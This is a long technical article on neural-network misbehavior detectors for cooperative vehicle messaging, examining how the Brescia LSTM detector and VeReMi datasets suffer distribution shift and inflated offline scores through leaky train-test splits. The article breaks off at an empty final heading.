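# Moving neural misbehavior detectors from offline training to live cooperative driving: measuring and reducing distribution shift

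## What the detector does, and what it means for its data to shift

Vehicles that drive cooperatively brake and accelerate partly in response to radio messages from other vehicles. A misbehavior detector is a program, often a neural network, that checks those messages and raises an alarm when their content looks false. Engineers train such a network on stored messages, but it then has to check live ones, in traffic that may differ from the traffic behind the training data. This difference is called distribution shift.

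In *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno, at the University of Brescia, trained a neural network on messages from simulated city traffic to assign one of nine labels, "genuine" or one of eight types of misbehavior. In offline tests on data held out from training, it gave the right label about 95% of the time. They then ran it inside simulated cars in highway platoons. *A neural-network based anomaly detection system and a safety protocol* (Franceschini, 2024) reports that after this move from city data to highway driving, the network named the type correctly only about half the time but still raised an alarm against nearly every misbehaving vehicle.

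### Driving on other vehicles' messages

In cooperative driving, vehicles coordinate by radio towards a common goal, such as crossing an intersection efficiently or avoiding a crash. The Brescia group chose the platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader at close distance. An ordinary car can follow another with adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the gap with radar, lidar or cameras and reacts when the car in front changes speed. With cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the car in front also transmits its speed and acceleration by radio, so the follower can react before the gap has changed much.

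CACC lets cars follow each other more closely than ACC does. In the Brescia simulations, at 100 km/h, followers kept about 15 m apart under CACC and needed about 35 m under ACC. CACC also has an advantage in string stability, which means that a spacing error does not grow as it passes from car to car. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2017) points out that ACC cannot achieve string stability with a fixed gap in metres, while CACC in theory can.

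In Europe the message that carries this information is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards body, specifies that a car's CAM contains the time, the car's position and state of motion, and attributes such as its dimensions and type. The car can send it to every station within direct radio range. How often it does so depends on how much its position or speed has changed and on how busy the radio channel is. The cooperative vehicles that Volkswagen distributes in Europe already use CAMs, according to *Cooperative Awareness Messages* (Bauder, 2023).

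### Why a valid signature is not enough

Each message carries a digital signature, which the sender makes with a private key and the receiver checks against a certificate. A valid signature shows that the message came from the holder of a legitimate key and wasn't altered on the way, so outsiders can't impersonate a car or edit its messages undetected. But it doesn't show that the values in the message are true. According to van der Heijden and colleagues, an attacker can get hold of a key through malware in the entertainment system, by tampering with the vehicle, or by extracting the key from an old security module. A car with a broken satellite receiver can also sign a wrong position without any attacker being involved.

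In both cases, a correctly signed message carries false content, which is called misbehavior. Four of the eight types in the Brescia work falsify position: a frozen position, a random one, the true one plus an offset, and "eventual stop", where the position freezes and the reported speed drops to zero. Two falsify speed, with random values or an offset. In the remaining two, the car sends data it received earlier from neighbours. Synchronized clocks let a receiver reject a stale copy of another car's message, but here the sender signs the old data itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) includes a borderline type, in which every field in the message is correct but the message is sent late (V2X is short for "vehicle to everything").

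In one platoon attack that van der Heijden and colleagues illustrate, a follower broadcasts an acceleration of −30 m/s², roughly three times what good brakes can achieve. They tested three CACC controllers and found that attacks using jamming or false data succeeded against all three.

### From five messages to a label

The Brescia detector collects messages from one sender in non-overlapping groups of five, called windows. Vehicles in platoons usually send ten messages a second, so a window takes half a second. The detector subtracts the first message from each of the other four to produce a table of four rows and six columns: elapsed time, change in position (x and y), change in speed (x and y) and change in acceleration.

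If a car starts at 1 m/s, gains 1 m/s every second and sends one message a second, its speed column is 1, 2, 3, 4 and its position column is 1.5, 4, 7.5, 12. If its reported position freezes, the speed column stays the same but the position column becomes all zeros, and the network has to learn to recognize that contradiction. The subtraction also removes the car's absolute location, which matters because all the training positions lie in the city of Luxembourg, and a network that learned the city's coordinates would be useless anywhere else.

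The program then rescales each column with the mean and standard deviation of the training data and passes the rows, in order, to a long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM is a recurrent network, one that reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. At step t it has the new row xₜ, its previous output hₜ₋₁ and its memory Cₜ₋₁. From the first two it computes three "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1:

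- forget gate: fₜ = σ(W_f[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_f)
- input gate: iₜ = σ(W_i[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_i)
- output gate: oₜ = σ(W_o[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_o)

The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights W and b. A similar formula, C̃ₜ = tanh(W_C[hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_C), computes candidate content for the memory. The updated memory is Cₜ = fₜ·Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ·C̃ₜ, with multiplication element by element, so the forget gate fₜ controls how much old memory remains and the input gate iₜ controls how much new content enters. The output is hₜ = oₜ·tanh(Cₜ).

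After the fourth row, the output is 256 numbers that summarize the window. A layer of 156 units combines them, and a final layer produces nine scores that add up to 1, one for "genuine" and one for each type of misbehavior. The highest score determines the label. Type classification requires exactly the right label, while binary detection only requires telling genuine from misbehavior. If the network labels an eventual stop as a data replay, it gets the type wrong but still detects misbehavior, so type classification performance can collapse while binary detection performance holds steady.

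### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a detector classifies 1,000 windows, of which 300 come from misbehaving senders. The counts are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Genuine | 7 | 693 | 700 |

Accuracy is the share of all windows classified correctly, (285 + 693)/1,000 = 97.8%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 285/292 = 97.6%. Recall is the share of misbehaving windows that trigger an alarm, 285/300 = 95%. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine windows that trigger an alarm, 7/700 = 1%. With nine labels, accuracy is defined the same way, and precision and recall are calculated separately for each label.

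Recall and the false alarm rate each use a single row of the table, so they do not depend on how common misbehavior is. Accuracy and precision combine counts from different rows, so they change with the proportion of misbehavior in the data.

### The kinds of shift

Write x for the input, here the four-by-six table, and y for the true label. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift, their name for distribution shift, as any difference between the joint distribution P(x, y) in training and the one in use. That joint distribution factors in two ways:

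P(x, y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y) is how often each label occurs. P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and P(x|y) is the distribution of inputs that have a given label.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. A platoon at 100 km/h produces different windows from a queue at a traffic light, but a position that jumps 5 km in a tenth of a second is false on either road. A real classifier still loses accuracy on inputs that were rare in training, because it has learned P(y|x) badly there. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (2026) reports a possible example from a related task, predicting how platoons move. Among models trained on HighD, a set of German highway recordings, an LSTM-based model had the lowest speed error on HighD itself. On two American highways, its error was 3.3 and 3.7 m/s, against about 1.3 m/s for the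 paper's own model. The recordings differ in more than the road, so covariate shift may not be the only cause.

**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. In VeReMi, the public dataset of simulated messages used for the Brescia detector, 30% of vehicles misbehave. If only one window in 1,000 were false on a real road, the detector in the table, given 100,000 windows, would catch 95 of the 100 false ones but also flag 999 genuine ones. Its precision would drop from 97.6% to under 9%, while its accuracy would rise to 99%. Label shift also moves the best decision boundary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with two bell curves centred on −1.5 and 1.5. If each curve has a variance of 0.5, the best boundary moves from 0 to about −0.23 when the right-hand class grows from half of the data to four fifths.

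**Concept shift** is a change in P(y|x): the same input should now get a different label. In city data, a window in which position, speed and acceleration do not change probably comes from a car at a red light. In a platoon at a steady 100 km/h, the same window means that the reported position has frozen. The Brescia inputs contain changes in speed but not speed itself, so the two windows look alike apart from the spacing of the messages. Adding the absolute speed would separate them. Franceschini left it out on purpose to keep city speeds from biasing the network, so a step that reduces covariate shift can make concept shift possible.

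Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve "covariate shift" for problems where the inputs cause the label, and *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) also associates it with such problems. In misbehavior detection, the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Under the strict scheme, a new road that changes what genuine messages look like is therefore a concept shift, because it changes P(x|y). *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) classifies shifts by the probabilities alone. That convention is more convenient for a detector, because what matters in practice is whether a given window should still get the same label.

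Cases where both factors change are probably not rare for vehicles, although Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought they were rare and considered them impossible to solve. The Brescia move changed the road, the message rate and the share of misbehaving senders together. Franceschini also changed some of the misbehavior, limiting position offsets to 10 m along each axis, whereas VeReMi's go up to 300 m. In *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, Tasche (2026) studies one tractable family of these cases, in which a label shift and a covariate shift follow one another, and notes the criticism that either assumption alone is too narrow for common tasks.

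The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that can occur under it. In a **support mismatch**, live inputs take values that never occurred in training. VeReMi's cars send one message a second, so the elapsed-time column contains values of 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds, or more where messages are missing. In the platoons, the values are 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. This is worse than a new mix of familiar inputs because the network has to extrapolate to values it was never trained on, and its output may be wrong.

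The definitions also fail when an input never occurs in training, because P(y|x) has no training value there and nobody can say whether it changed. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) identifies this flaw in the usual measures and instead compares labels at pairs of inputs, one from each distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) chooses the pairs by optimal transport, which roughly means matching the two sets of inputs so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. The result then depends on how someone chooses to measure the distance between two windows.

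### Lower scores without a change in traffic

The detector may perform worse at run time because the vehicle's software computes different inputs from the same messages, even if the traffic has not changed. Franceschini trained the network in Python and ran it inside a C++ simulator, so the subtraction, column order and rescaling had to match in both programs. If the C++ code swapped two columns, the network would receive strange inputs even on the streets of Luxembourg. Running the same stored messages through both programs could distinguish this fault from a real covariate shift, because the outputs should be identical. Comparing the input distributions could not, since P(x) changes in both cases.

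Some of the fall from 95% offline to about 50% at run time may also come from when and how the run-time test scores the detector. The offline score counts every window. At run time, Franceschini scored each simulation once, and counted the type as correct only if the first alarm came within two windows of the onset and named the right type. The result therefore depends entirely on the first second after onset, when a window can hold three genuine messages followed by two false ones. VeReMi has no such mixed windows, because its vehicles misbehave from the start or never. Only the offline figure includes genuine windows, but they explain very little of the fall, since the eight types alone average about 94% in Franceschini and colleagues' offline results. A like-for-like comparison would let the detector keep labelling after its first alarm, without affecting the driving, and score each later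 window separately.

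## Training the detector and reading its offline score

A like-for-like comparison also needs an offline score that measures what it appears to measure. Franceschini and colleagues report a score of 95.22%, which depends on the simulated traffic they used, how they divided and labelled the messages, and which windows they held out for testing.

### The traffic behind the number

Before 2018, research groups tested misbehavior detectors on simulations of their own design, so comparing two detectors meant rebuilding one of them. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published a common set of message logs with five attacks, all on position. They acknowledged that no dataset can fully replace a detailed analysis of a detector. Kamel, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *VeReMi Extension*, added simulated sensor errors, new attacks and more data, and the Brescia group used this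 larger version.

The simulated cars in VeReMi Extension drive through 1.61 km² of Luxembourg. The logs cover the morning rush from 7:00 to 9:00 and a quieter period from 14:00 to 16:00. Every car broadcasts once a second, and 30% of the cars misbehave. Each of the 19 types of misbehavior has its own simulation in each period. VeReMi's website is inconsistent about whether the dataset includes highway traffic. Its *Extension* page lists highway scenarios, but the comparison table on its *Datasets* page marks them as missing.

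The 2020 version comes without labels. For each simulation, it has one log per car of all the messages that car received, and a ground truth file of the values the senders should have transmitted. Franceschini and colleagues matched the two by message number. If any value differed, they labelled the message with that simulation's misbehavior, and otherwise they labelled it genuine. For example, if a car in the frozen-position simulation logs a message that puts its neighbour at x = 310 m, but the ground truth puts the neighbour at x = 352 m, the message gets the label "constant position". Another group's paper, *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024), describes the same procedure.

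### From logs to training windows

One broadcast reaches several cars and so appears in several logs. Franceschini grouped the messages by receiver and sender, sorted each group by sending time and split it into non-overlapping windows of five messages. A group of 23 messages gives four windows, and the last three messages are discarded. Five was a compromise, because longer windows contain more of a car's movement but delay the decision. Short windows that do not overlap also need little memory and only one classification for every five messages.

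Each window takes the label of its last message. Franceschini and colleagues argue that this helps catch an attack that begins at the end of a window. But in VeReMi no car changes its behavior midway, so all five messages in a window have the same label and the rule doesn't affect training.

To fill the acceleration column, Franceschini calculated the length of the acceleration vector and made it negative if the vector's direction differed from the car's heading by more than 90°. His printed code subtracts one angle from the other without allowing for the jump from 360° back to 0°. If a car's heading is 1° and its acceleration points to 359°, it is speeding up almost straight ahead, but the code calculates a difference of 358° and makes the value negative, as if the car were braking. An offline score is unlikely to reveal this kind of fault, because it distorts the training and validation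 windows alike.

Genuine windows far outnumber those of any single type of misbehavior. Franceschini and colleagues kept the same number of windows for each of the eight types and twice that number of genuine ones, to bias the network slightly against raising an alarm. The balanced data are therefore 20% genuine and 80% misbehaving, almost the reverse of the proportions in the original traffic.

The network is small, with about 311,000 adjustable weights. The LSTM layer has 269,312, the layer of 156 units has 40,092 and the output layer has 1,413. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p, where p is the score the network assigns to the right label, so a confident wrong answer gets the largest penalty. The program updates the weights after every 64 windows and makes at most 100 passes through the data.

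### What makes up the 95%

Franceschini and colleagues report how often the network named each label correctly on the validation windows, and what it chose when it was wrong:

| True label | What the car sends | Correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | True values | 98.9% | Eventual stop, 0.5% |
| Constant position | The same position every time | 84.2% | Eventual stop, 15.3% |
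| Random position | A new random position every time | 99.7% | Disruptive, 0.2% |
| Position offset | True position plus a random offset | 99.0% | Genuine, 0.5% |
| Random speed | A new random speed every time | 95.2% | Speed offset, 4.7% |
| Speed offset | True speed plus a random offset | 96.8% | Random speed, 2.8% |
| Eventual stop | A frozen position and zero speed | 98.9% | Genuine, 0.9% |
| Disruptive | Old data from random neighbours | 94.7% | Data replay, 4.9% |
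| Data replay | Old data from one chosen neighbour | 86.4% | Genuine, 6.0% |

If genuine windows count double, as they do in the balanced data, these rows average 95.3%, which agrees with the reported accuracy. The same network would score 97.5% with VeReMi's own mix of 70% genuine and 30% misbehaving, so the group's balancing lowers the reported accuracy by more than two points.

The same results are better when scored as binary detection, which only separates misbehaving windows from genuine ones. On average, the network labels 1.0% of misbehaving windows as genuine and raises a false alarm on 1.1% of genuine ones. This is about 99% accuracy on the distinction that matters most for a following car, but Franceschini says real traffic requires between 99.9% and 99.999%.

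The detector mistakes constant position for eventual stop because of the subtraction. Both types produce zeros in the position columns. The reported speed should separate them, but the network receives only changes in speed, which are zero for both types unless the car brakes or accelerates. The detector rarely mistakes eventual stop for constant position (0.1%), presumably because every eventual-stop window has zeros for both position and speed changes, while only some constant-position windows do, so "eventual stop" is the better guess for such a window.

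The detector mistakes data replay for genuine behaviour more often than any other type of misbehaviour. The sender transmits values that were true for a neighbour, so position, speed and acceleration agree with one another. The most obvious contradiction is that these values place the sender where the neighbour was, but the subtraction removes that contradiction.

The score is also higher because Franceschini left out some kinds of misbehavior. He excluded constant speed, since a platoon aims for it, and constant offsets of position and speed. A constant offset c cancels in the subtraction, (p₁ + c) − (p₀ + c) = p₁ − p₀, so a window that has one throughout is identical to a genuine window. He reasoned that at run time the first false message would show up as a jump, which the network would recognize from its training on random offsets. That is sensible for a car that starts misbehaving on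 the road, but it does not help with offline windows that have the offset throughout. The network classifies about 9.5 of every 10 parts of the balanced data correctly. Adding two parts of the same size that it cannot distinguish from genuine messages would lower its accuracy to roughly 9.5 in 12, or 79%.

### Why the score may be too high

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 security papers for ten common pitfalls. Franceschini's code has signs of two of them. One is data snooping, in which a model benefits from information it would not have in practice. The other is biased parameter selection, in which researchers tune a model on the same data they later use to score it.

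The split is the most worrying part, because the code shuffles all the windows and puts a random third of them into the validation set. A car's drive through Luxembourg therefore ends up in both sets, with one window in training and the next in validation. The thesis reports an accuracy of almost 94% with this split. The paper reports 95.22% and gives a validation share of 23%.

Some windows may even appear in both the training and validation sets. If four receivers log the same five messages as a window and one copy lands in the validation set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is 1 − 0.33³, or about 96%. Receivers that first heard the sender at different moments will cut its message sequence in different places, so their windows overlap without being identical. The random thinning of genuine windows also removes some of the copies.

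Repeated traffic adds more copies. Franceschini notes that VeReMi's simulations repeat the same one with a different misbehavior each time. If so, a genuine car makes the same drive in the logs for every misbehavior type. The copies have little reason to diverge, because false messages do not change how anyone drives. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* that receivers' decisions do not feed back into VeReMi's traffic.

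The code also fits the scaler before the split, so the means and standard deviations used for training include the validation windows. This is a well-known mistake, but it probably has little effect here. With 100,000 windows, the mean of a random 67% would typically differ from the mean of the whole set by about 0.2% of a standard deviation. The mistake would matter more if the held-out data came from another road, because the scaler would then contain information about a road that was supposed to be new to the detector.

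The remaining problem is that early stopping tends to inflate the reported accuracy. After each pass through the training data, the program measures accuracy on the validation windows. It stops after ten passes without an improvement of at least 0.1 percentage points and restores the weights from the best pass. The reported accuracy comes from those same windows, so it includes some luck. With 30,000 independent validation windows, chance would move an accuracy near 95% by about 0.13 points, so choosing the best of several dozen passes might add a few tenths of a point. Franceschini also chose the learning rate after trying several values, which adds to the bias if he compared them on the validation set. Measuring the final accuracy on a third set of windows, unused until then, would remove this bias.

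Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these adds to the 95.22%. The copied and neighbouring windows are the most suspect, because a network with 311,000 weights can memorize part of its training data, which would raise its score whenever validation contained a near copy. But the network also flagged nearly every misbehaving car in a highway platoon. Memorizing drives through Luxembourg would hardly have helped with that, so it must have learned something more general as well. A handful of training runs that correct one problem at a time would show how much each contributes.

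### Stricter ways to split the data

The usual remedy is a grouped split, which puts all windows from the same group, such as a vehicle or a road, into either training or testing. The choice of group determines what the score measures.

| Held out | What the score measures | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Performance on new cars in familiar traffic | Replayed messages carry one car's movements into another car's windows |
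| Time | Performance on later traffic on familiar roads | Traffic density may change too |
| Road or scenario | Performance in new surroundings | Several properties change at once |
| Type of misbehavior | Whether the network flags false content of a new kind | Only binary detection makes sense |

Holding out vehicles in VeReMi requires keeping each car on the same side of the train-test split in all the repeated simulations. The 2020 version also includes pseudonym changes, where a car switches the temporary identity in its messages, so a split by pseudonym could treat one car as several. Even a correct split by sender leaks data in the two replay types. If car B replays messages from car A, A's drive can be in the training set as genuine and in the test set as B's replay.

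A split by time avoids that if it cuts every simulation at the same moment and leaves a gap longer than the delay between a message and its replay. VeReMi has two periods, so a simple version is to train on the morning and test on the afternoon. The network would then be tested on new drives, in lighter traffic but on the same streets.

*NOVA* (2026) illustrates how much test results can differ, although it models human driving rather than misbehavior. Its models were trained on recordings of Californian highways. On vehicles held out from training, they recognized 94 to 96% of cases where the driver stayed in lane, but only 40 to 60% of lane changes. On city recordings with an average speed of 8.5 m/s, the car-following model explained only 2.16% of the variation. Testing on held-out vehicles would not have revealed this poor fit to city driving, because all of those vehicles were on a highway.

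To hold out a type of misbehavior, one would train the network on seven types and test it on the eighth. The network has no label for the eighth type, so any label other than "genuine" has to count as a success. The test is easier if a similar type remains in the training data. With eventual stop held out, for example, the network could still learn about frozen positions from the constant-position cars. Removing both of these types at once, or both replay types, would be a harder test and closer to what a detector faces when an attacker tries something new.

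### VeReMi NextGen

The newest version of the dataset, VeReMi NextGen, includes some of these precautions. Hermann, Remmers and colleagues prepared it for a conference in June 2026, using traffic from the German city of Ingolstadt. According to VeReMi's *NextGen* page, it covers 10.2 km² and contains city and highway driving, each at 2:00 in light traffic and at 7:00 in heavy traffic. Drivers are normal, cautious or aggressive. A fifth of the vehicles attack, using one of 15 attack types, six of them new. The new types include reversed heading, feigned braking and reporting zero speed while moving.

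Some of these attacks would be undetectable from the Brescia inputs, whatever network was used. NextGen includes constant offsets of position and speed, which cancel in the subtraction if they last for the whole window. A reversed heading would show up only indirectly, by flipping the sign of the acceleration. Franceschini dropped the heading column from the input, but his code still uses the heading to choose that sign.

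Every message in NextGen already has a label. A message is labeled an attack only if at least one value deviates significantly from the truth, so a slightly false message from an attacker counts as legitimate. The Brescia procedure labels any difference from the truth, however small, as misbehavior. A detector's scores on the two datasets would therefore differ even if it behaved the same way on both.

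The dataset also comes with a fixed split, with half of the simulated time for training, a tenth for validation and two fifths for testing. The test traffic drives in a separate part of the area, so a team can use the validation set to decide when to stop training and still test the network on streets it was not trained on. The fixed split is especially important because the dataset's creators simulated the traffic once and added the attacks to the recorded messages afterwards. The 15 attack subsets therefore share the same underlying drives, and a random split would spread copies of the same drive across the training, validation and test sets.

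However, all three parts contain all 15 attacks and both kinds of road, so the standard test measures performance on new streets of a familiar kind, under familiar attacks. For a test closer to the Brescia move, a team would have to train on the city subsets alone and test on the highway subsets, which the folder structure allows. VeReMi's website has no results from such a test, and no figures to support its claim that NextGen's attacks are harder to detect than those of the 2020 version. Researchers still use the older data in 2026, for example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*.

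### A detector trained on platoons

Training on platoon messages from the start would avoid the move from city to highway. *AttentionGuard* (Li, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) did this with simulated platoons of six or seven vehicles on a straight highway. The leader drove at 50 to 150 km/h, the vehicles used one of four controllers, and the attacker was either the leader or the third vehicle. The simulations covered nine types of attack, during steady driving or while a vehicle joined or left the platoon. The detector is a transformer, a network that processes all ten time steps of a window together instead of one after another.

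The data come from six random seeds, the starting numbers that determine the chance events in a simulation. Two runs with the same seed are identical until an attack affects a vehicle's controller, so a careful split would keep all runs with the same seed on the same side. Li and colleagues report an 80/20 split but don't say whether they drew it by seed, by run or by window. In their finest setting, the ten-step window advances one step at a time, so if they drew windows at random, a validation window could share nine of its steps with a training window. They also normalized the data with the mean and variance of all the files, as in the Brescia code.

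Their results suggest that they may have held out a whole seed for the final evaluation. One evaluation covers 8.24 million time steps, which is in line with five of the six seeds, at 8.1 to 8.4 million each, whereas a fifth of all the data would be 10.2 million. Accuracy reached 0.96 on both the training and the validation data, but the evaluation tables give only 0.88 to 0.91 for the general model, which takes input from the whole platoon. If one seed was held out, this drop of five to eight points roughly indicates how much an easier split can inflate a platoon detector's accuracy. The test would still be mild, because the random numbers would be new but the road, speeds, controllers and attacks would be the same.

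Li and colleagues also gave the general model data from a single vehicle, without retraining it. When the model made a decision every half second, its accuracy stayed at 0.88 or above for the four vehicles at the back but fell to 0.84 for the first follower and 0.80 for the second. They explain that attacks from the second follower (the third vehicle in line) don't affect either of these two vehicles, while the model had learned from the behavior of the whole platoon.

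The general model's published precision of 0.91 also needs careful reading, because it is an average over both classes, weighted by their size, and genuine steps make up 78% of the total. The model flagged 2,533,849 steps as attacks, and 1,704,274 of them were, so the precision of its alarms is 67%. The false alarms amount to 13% of all genuine steps.

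## Comparing the training data with live driving

Li and colleagues trained and tested their detector on the same simulated highway. The Brescia detector moved from the streets of Luxembourg to a straight highway, and almost every property of its data changed:

| Property | VeReMi city data | Brescia platoons | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message rate | 1 a second | 10 a second | Support mismatch in elapsed time, covariate shift in the other columns |
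| Speed | City speeds, with stops | 95 to 105 km/h | Covariate shift |
| Turns | At junctions | None | Covariate shift |
| Time a neighbor stays in range | Seconds for oncoming cars | The whole run of 120 s | Mild covariate shift |
| How attacks work | Offsets up to 300 m, replays from cars on any street | Offsets up to 10 m, replays from the same platoon | Concept shift, mostly in the type label |
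| When attacks start | With the car's first message | After 15 to 80 s | Support mismatch |
| How common attacks are | 30% of cars, 80% of balanced windows | One car in 4, 8 or 16 | Label shift |
| Lost messages | Enough to make many message pairs look impossible | Probably few | Covariate shift |

The start times come from Franceschini. Franceschini and colleagues give 15 to 30 s, although both describe 19,200 simulations with otherwise similar settings.

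The longer a sender stays in range, the more windows it contributes. *Physics Joins AI*, a later paper from the Brescia group (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues), puts the range of VeReMi's radios at about 200 m. Two cars travelling in opposite directions, each at 50 km/h, stay within that range for about 14 s, long enough for two windows of five messages, with four messages left over. A platoon follower receives messages from the car in front for the whole run, which gives 240 windows. The windows contain nothing about the receiver, so a window from a brief encounter looks no different from a window from a long one. But the platoon data consist of long series of nearly identical windows from a few senders.

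The label shift is larger than expected from the number of misbehaving cars. The platoons use the Ploeg controller, a type of CACC in which each follower uses only the messages of the car directly in front. If that car starts misbehaving after 47.5 s, the average in Franceschini's setup, its follower classifies 95 genuine windows before the first false one. The test stops at the first alarm, so about 1% of the windows this follower classifies are false, compared with 80% in training. The other followers get no false windows.

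Lost messages are a problem mainly in the city data. Ghiro and colleagues found that about 10% of consecutive message pairs in VeReMi imply implausible driving, such as a full 180° turn. The two messages in these pairs are usually far apart in time, probably because others between them collided or got lost. The traffic simulator can also turn a car by 90° within one 0.1 s step. In a platoon, the sender is only about 15 m ahead and drives straight, so both lost messages and abrupt turns should be rarer.

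### The same attack names with different data

Some of the simulated attacks have little in common with the originals besides the name. VeReMi's random-position attack draws positions from the simulated part of the city, while Franceschini's draws each coordinate from 0 to 10,000 m. The resulting position jumps in live driving can be far larger than any in training, but the reported positions are false in both settings, so the binary label doesn't change.

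Franceschini describes his eventual stop attack as identical to VeReMi's, but his printed code sets the position to zero instead of freezing it, so the car appears to jump to the origin of the map. Once the attack fills the whole window, the two versions look the same after the subtraction, but the window where the attack begins can contain a jump of hundreds of metres or more in the live version. The closest attacks in the training data are random position and replay. A network that picks either label gets the attack type wrong but still detects misbehavior.

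Data replay can change the binary label too. In Luxembourg, a car that replays a neighbor's data may claim to be driving down another street. In a platoon, all the cars drive in the same direction at almost the same speed, so after the subtraction, a window containing only one member's replayed data is almost identical to a genuine window. The best evidence of the attack is the jump from the sender's own position to its neighbor's, which happens only once, when the attack starts. Franceschini warned that his two replay attacks could be very different from VeReMi's.

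The position offset has a smaller problem. Franceschini's formulas add a separate random offset to each coordinate, but the printed code draws a single whole number from −10 to 10. If the program adds that number to both coordinates, about one in 21 supposedly false messages will be true, because the offset will be zero.

### Elapsed time after scaling

The change in message rate is the easiest to work through exactly. Franceschini's live program scales each message as it arrives, so the scaler presumably has one mean and one standard deviation per column, pooled over the four rows. Assume also that elapsed time runs from the first message of the window, as in Franceschini and colleagues' worked example, and that no messages are missing. The training column then contains 1, 2, 3 and 4 s in equal numbers. Its mean is 2.5 and its standard deviation is √1.25, or about 1.12. Subtracting the mean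 and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

| Row | Training time | Scaled | Live time | Scaled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | −1.34 | 0.1 s | −2.15 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 2 s | −0.45 | 0.2 s | −2.06 | −1.61 |
| 3 | 3 s | +0.45 | 0.3 s | −1.97 | −2.41 |
| 4 | 4 s | +1.34 | 0.4 s | −1.88 | −3.22 |

All four live values lie below the lowest training value, and they span 0.27 instead of 2.68.

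The shift's effect on the network depends on the weights learned for this column. Since the elapsed times are the same in every complete live window, the shift acts like a change to the constant b in each LSTM gate, and this change grows from row to row. In row 4, the change is −3.22 times the weight. A gate that would otherwise be at 0.5 falls to 0.42 if the weight is 0.1, and to 0.04 if the weight is 1.

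Training did little to favor one of these weights over the other, because the column had the same four values in every complete window, whatever the label, and so helped only where messages were missing. Two networks with equal offline scores could therefore react very differently to live messages. A simple check is to replace the elapsed times in the stored city windows with 0.1 to 0.4 s and run the windows through the network again. The new windows are physically absurd, with cars covering 14 m in a tenth of a second. If the network still classifies the genuine windows as genuine, it probably isn't using the column.

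The exact numbers depend on the assumptions. Franceschini grouped messages by sender and receiver and reports no limit on the time a window may cover, and Ghiro and colleagues state that they set no limit for VeReMi. A car that leaves radio range and returns a minute later can therefore produce a window with an elapsed time of more than 60 s. If 1% of the rows had an elapsed time of 60 s, the standard deviation would rise to 5.8 s. The ordinary training values would then run from −0.36 to +0.16 and the live ones from −0.51 to −0.46, just outside the usual range.

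The thesis defines the column differently, as the time between one message and the next. Under this definition, almost every training value is 1 s, and the standard deviation depends on how often messages are missing. If 10% of the gaps were 2 s long, the mean would be 1.1 and the standard deviation 0.3, so a live gap of 0.1 s would become −3.3 after scaling. With only 1% of the gaps at 2 s, the same live gap would become −9.1, so the mismatch gets worse as fewer training messages are missing. The mean and standard deviation in the saved scaler file would show which case applies.

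### Whether faster messages offset higher speed

Franceschini recognized that highway driving would produce larger changes in position than city driving. He argued that the higher message rate would in theory offset this, because each change covers one tenth as much time.

The platoon's higher message rate more than offsets its higher speed. At 50 km/h, a typical city speed limit, a car moves 13.9 m between messages sent at 1 Hz. At 100 km/h and 10 Hz, a platoon car moves only 2.8 m, one fifth as far. A city car sending at 1 Hz would move that distance between messages at 10 km/h. To offset a doubling of speed exactly, the platoon would have to send two messages a second.

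The other columns had no increase to offset. A change in speed depends on acceleration, which isn't higher in the platoon. The platoon's leader varies its speed by 5 km/h either way over a period of 10 s, so its speed changes by at most 0.35 m/s within a window. A city car pulling away at a gentle 1 m/s² gains 4 m/s within a window, more than ten times as much.

The relation between the columns also changes. When a car accelerates at 1 m/s² and sends messages at 1 Hz, its reported speed rises by 1 m/s per message, and each step in position is 1 m longer than the last. At 10 Hz, the speed rises by 0.1 m/s per message and the steps grow by 0.01 m. The ratio of step growth to speed increase is therefore 1 s at 1 Hz and 0.1 s at 10 Hz. A network that learned to check position against speed at 1 Hz learned the wrong ratio for the platoon, unless it also learned to use elapsed time.

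The scaler shrinks these small movements further because the false positions in the training data inflate its standard deviation. If VeReMi's 1.61 km² area were a square with 1.27 km sides, the random positions and random offsets in the balanced data would give the position columns a standard deviation of about 180 m. On that scale, the last row's value becomes 0.31 for a city car at 50 km/h (55.6 m), 0.06 for a genuine platoon car (11.1 m), and 0 for a frozen position. This rough estimate suggests that the network must distinguish genuine platoon driving from a frozen position by a very small difference in its inputs.

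### Windows with both genuine and false messages

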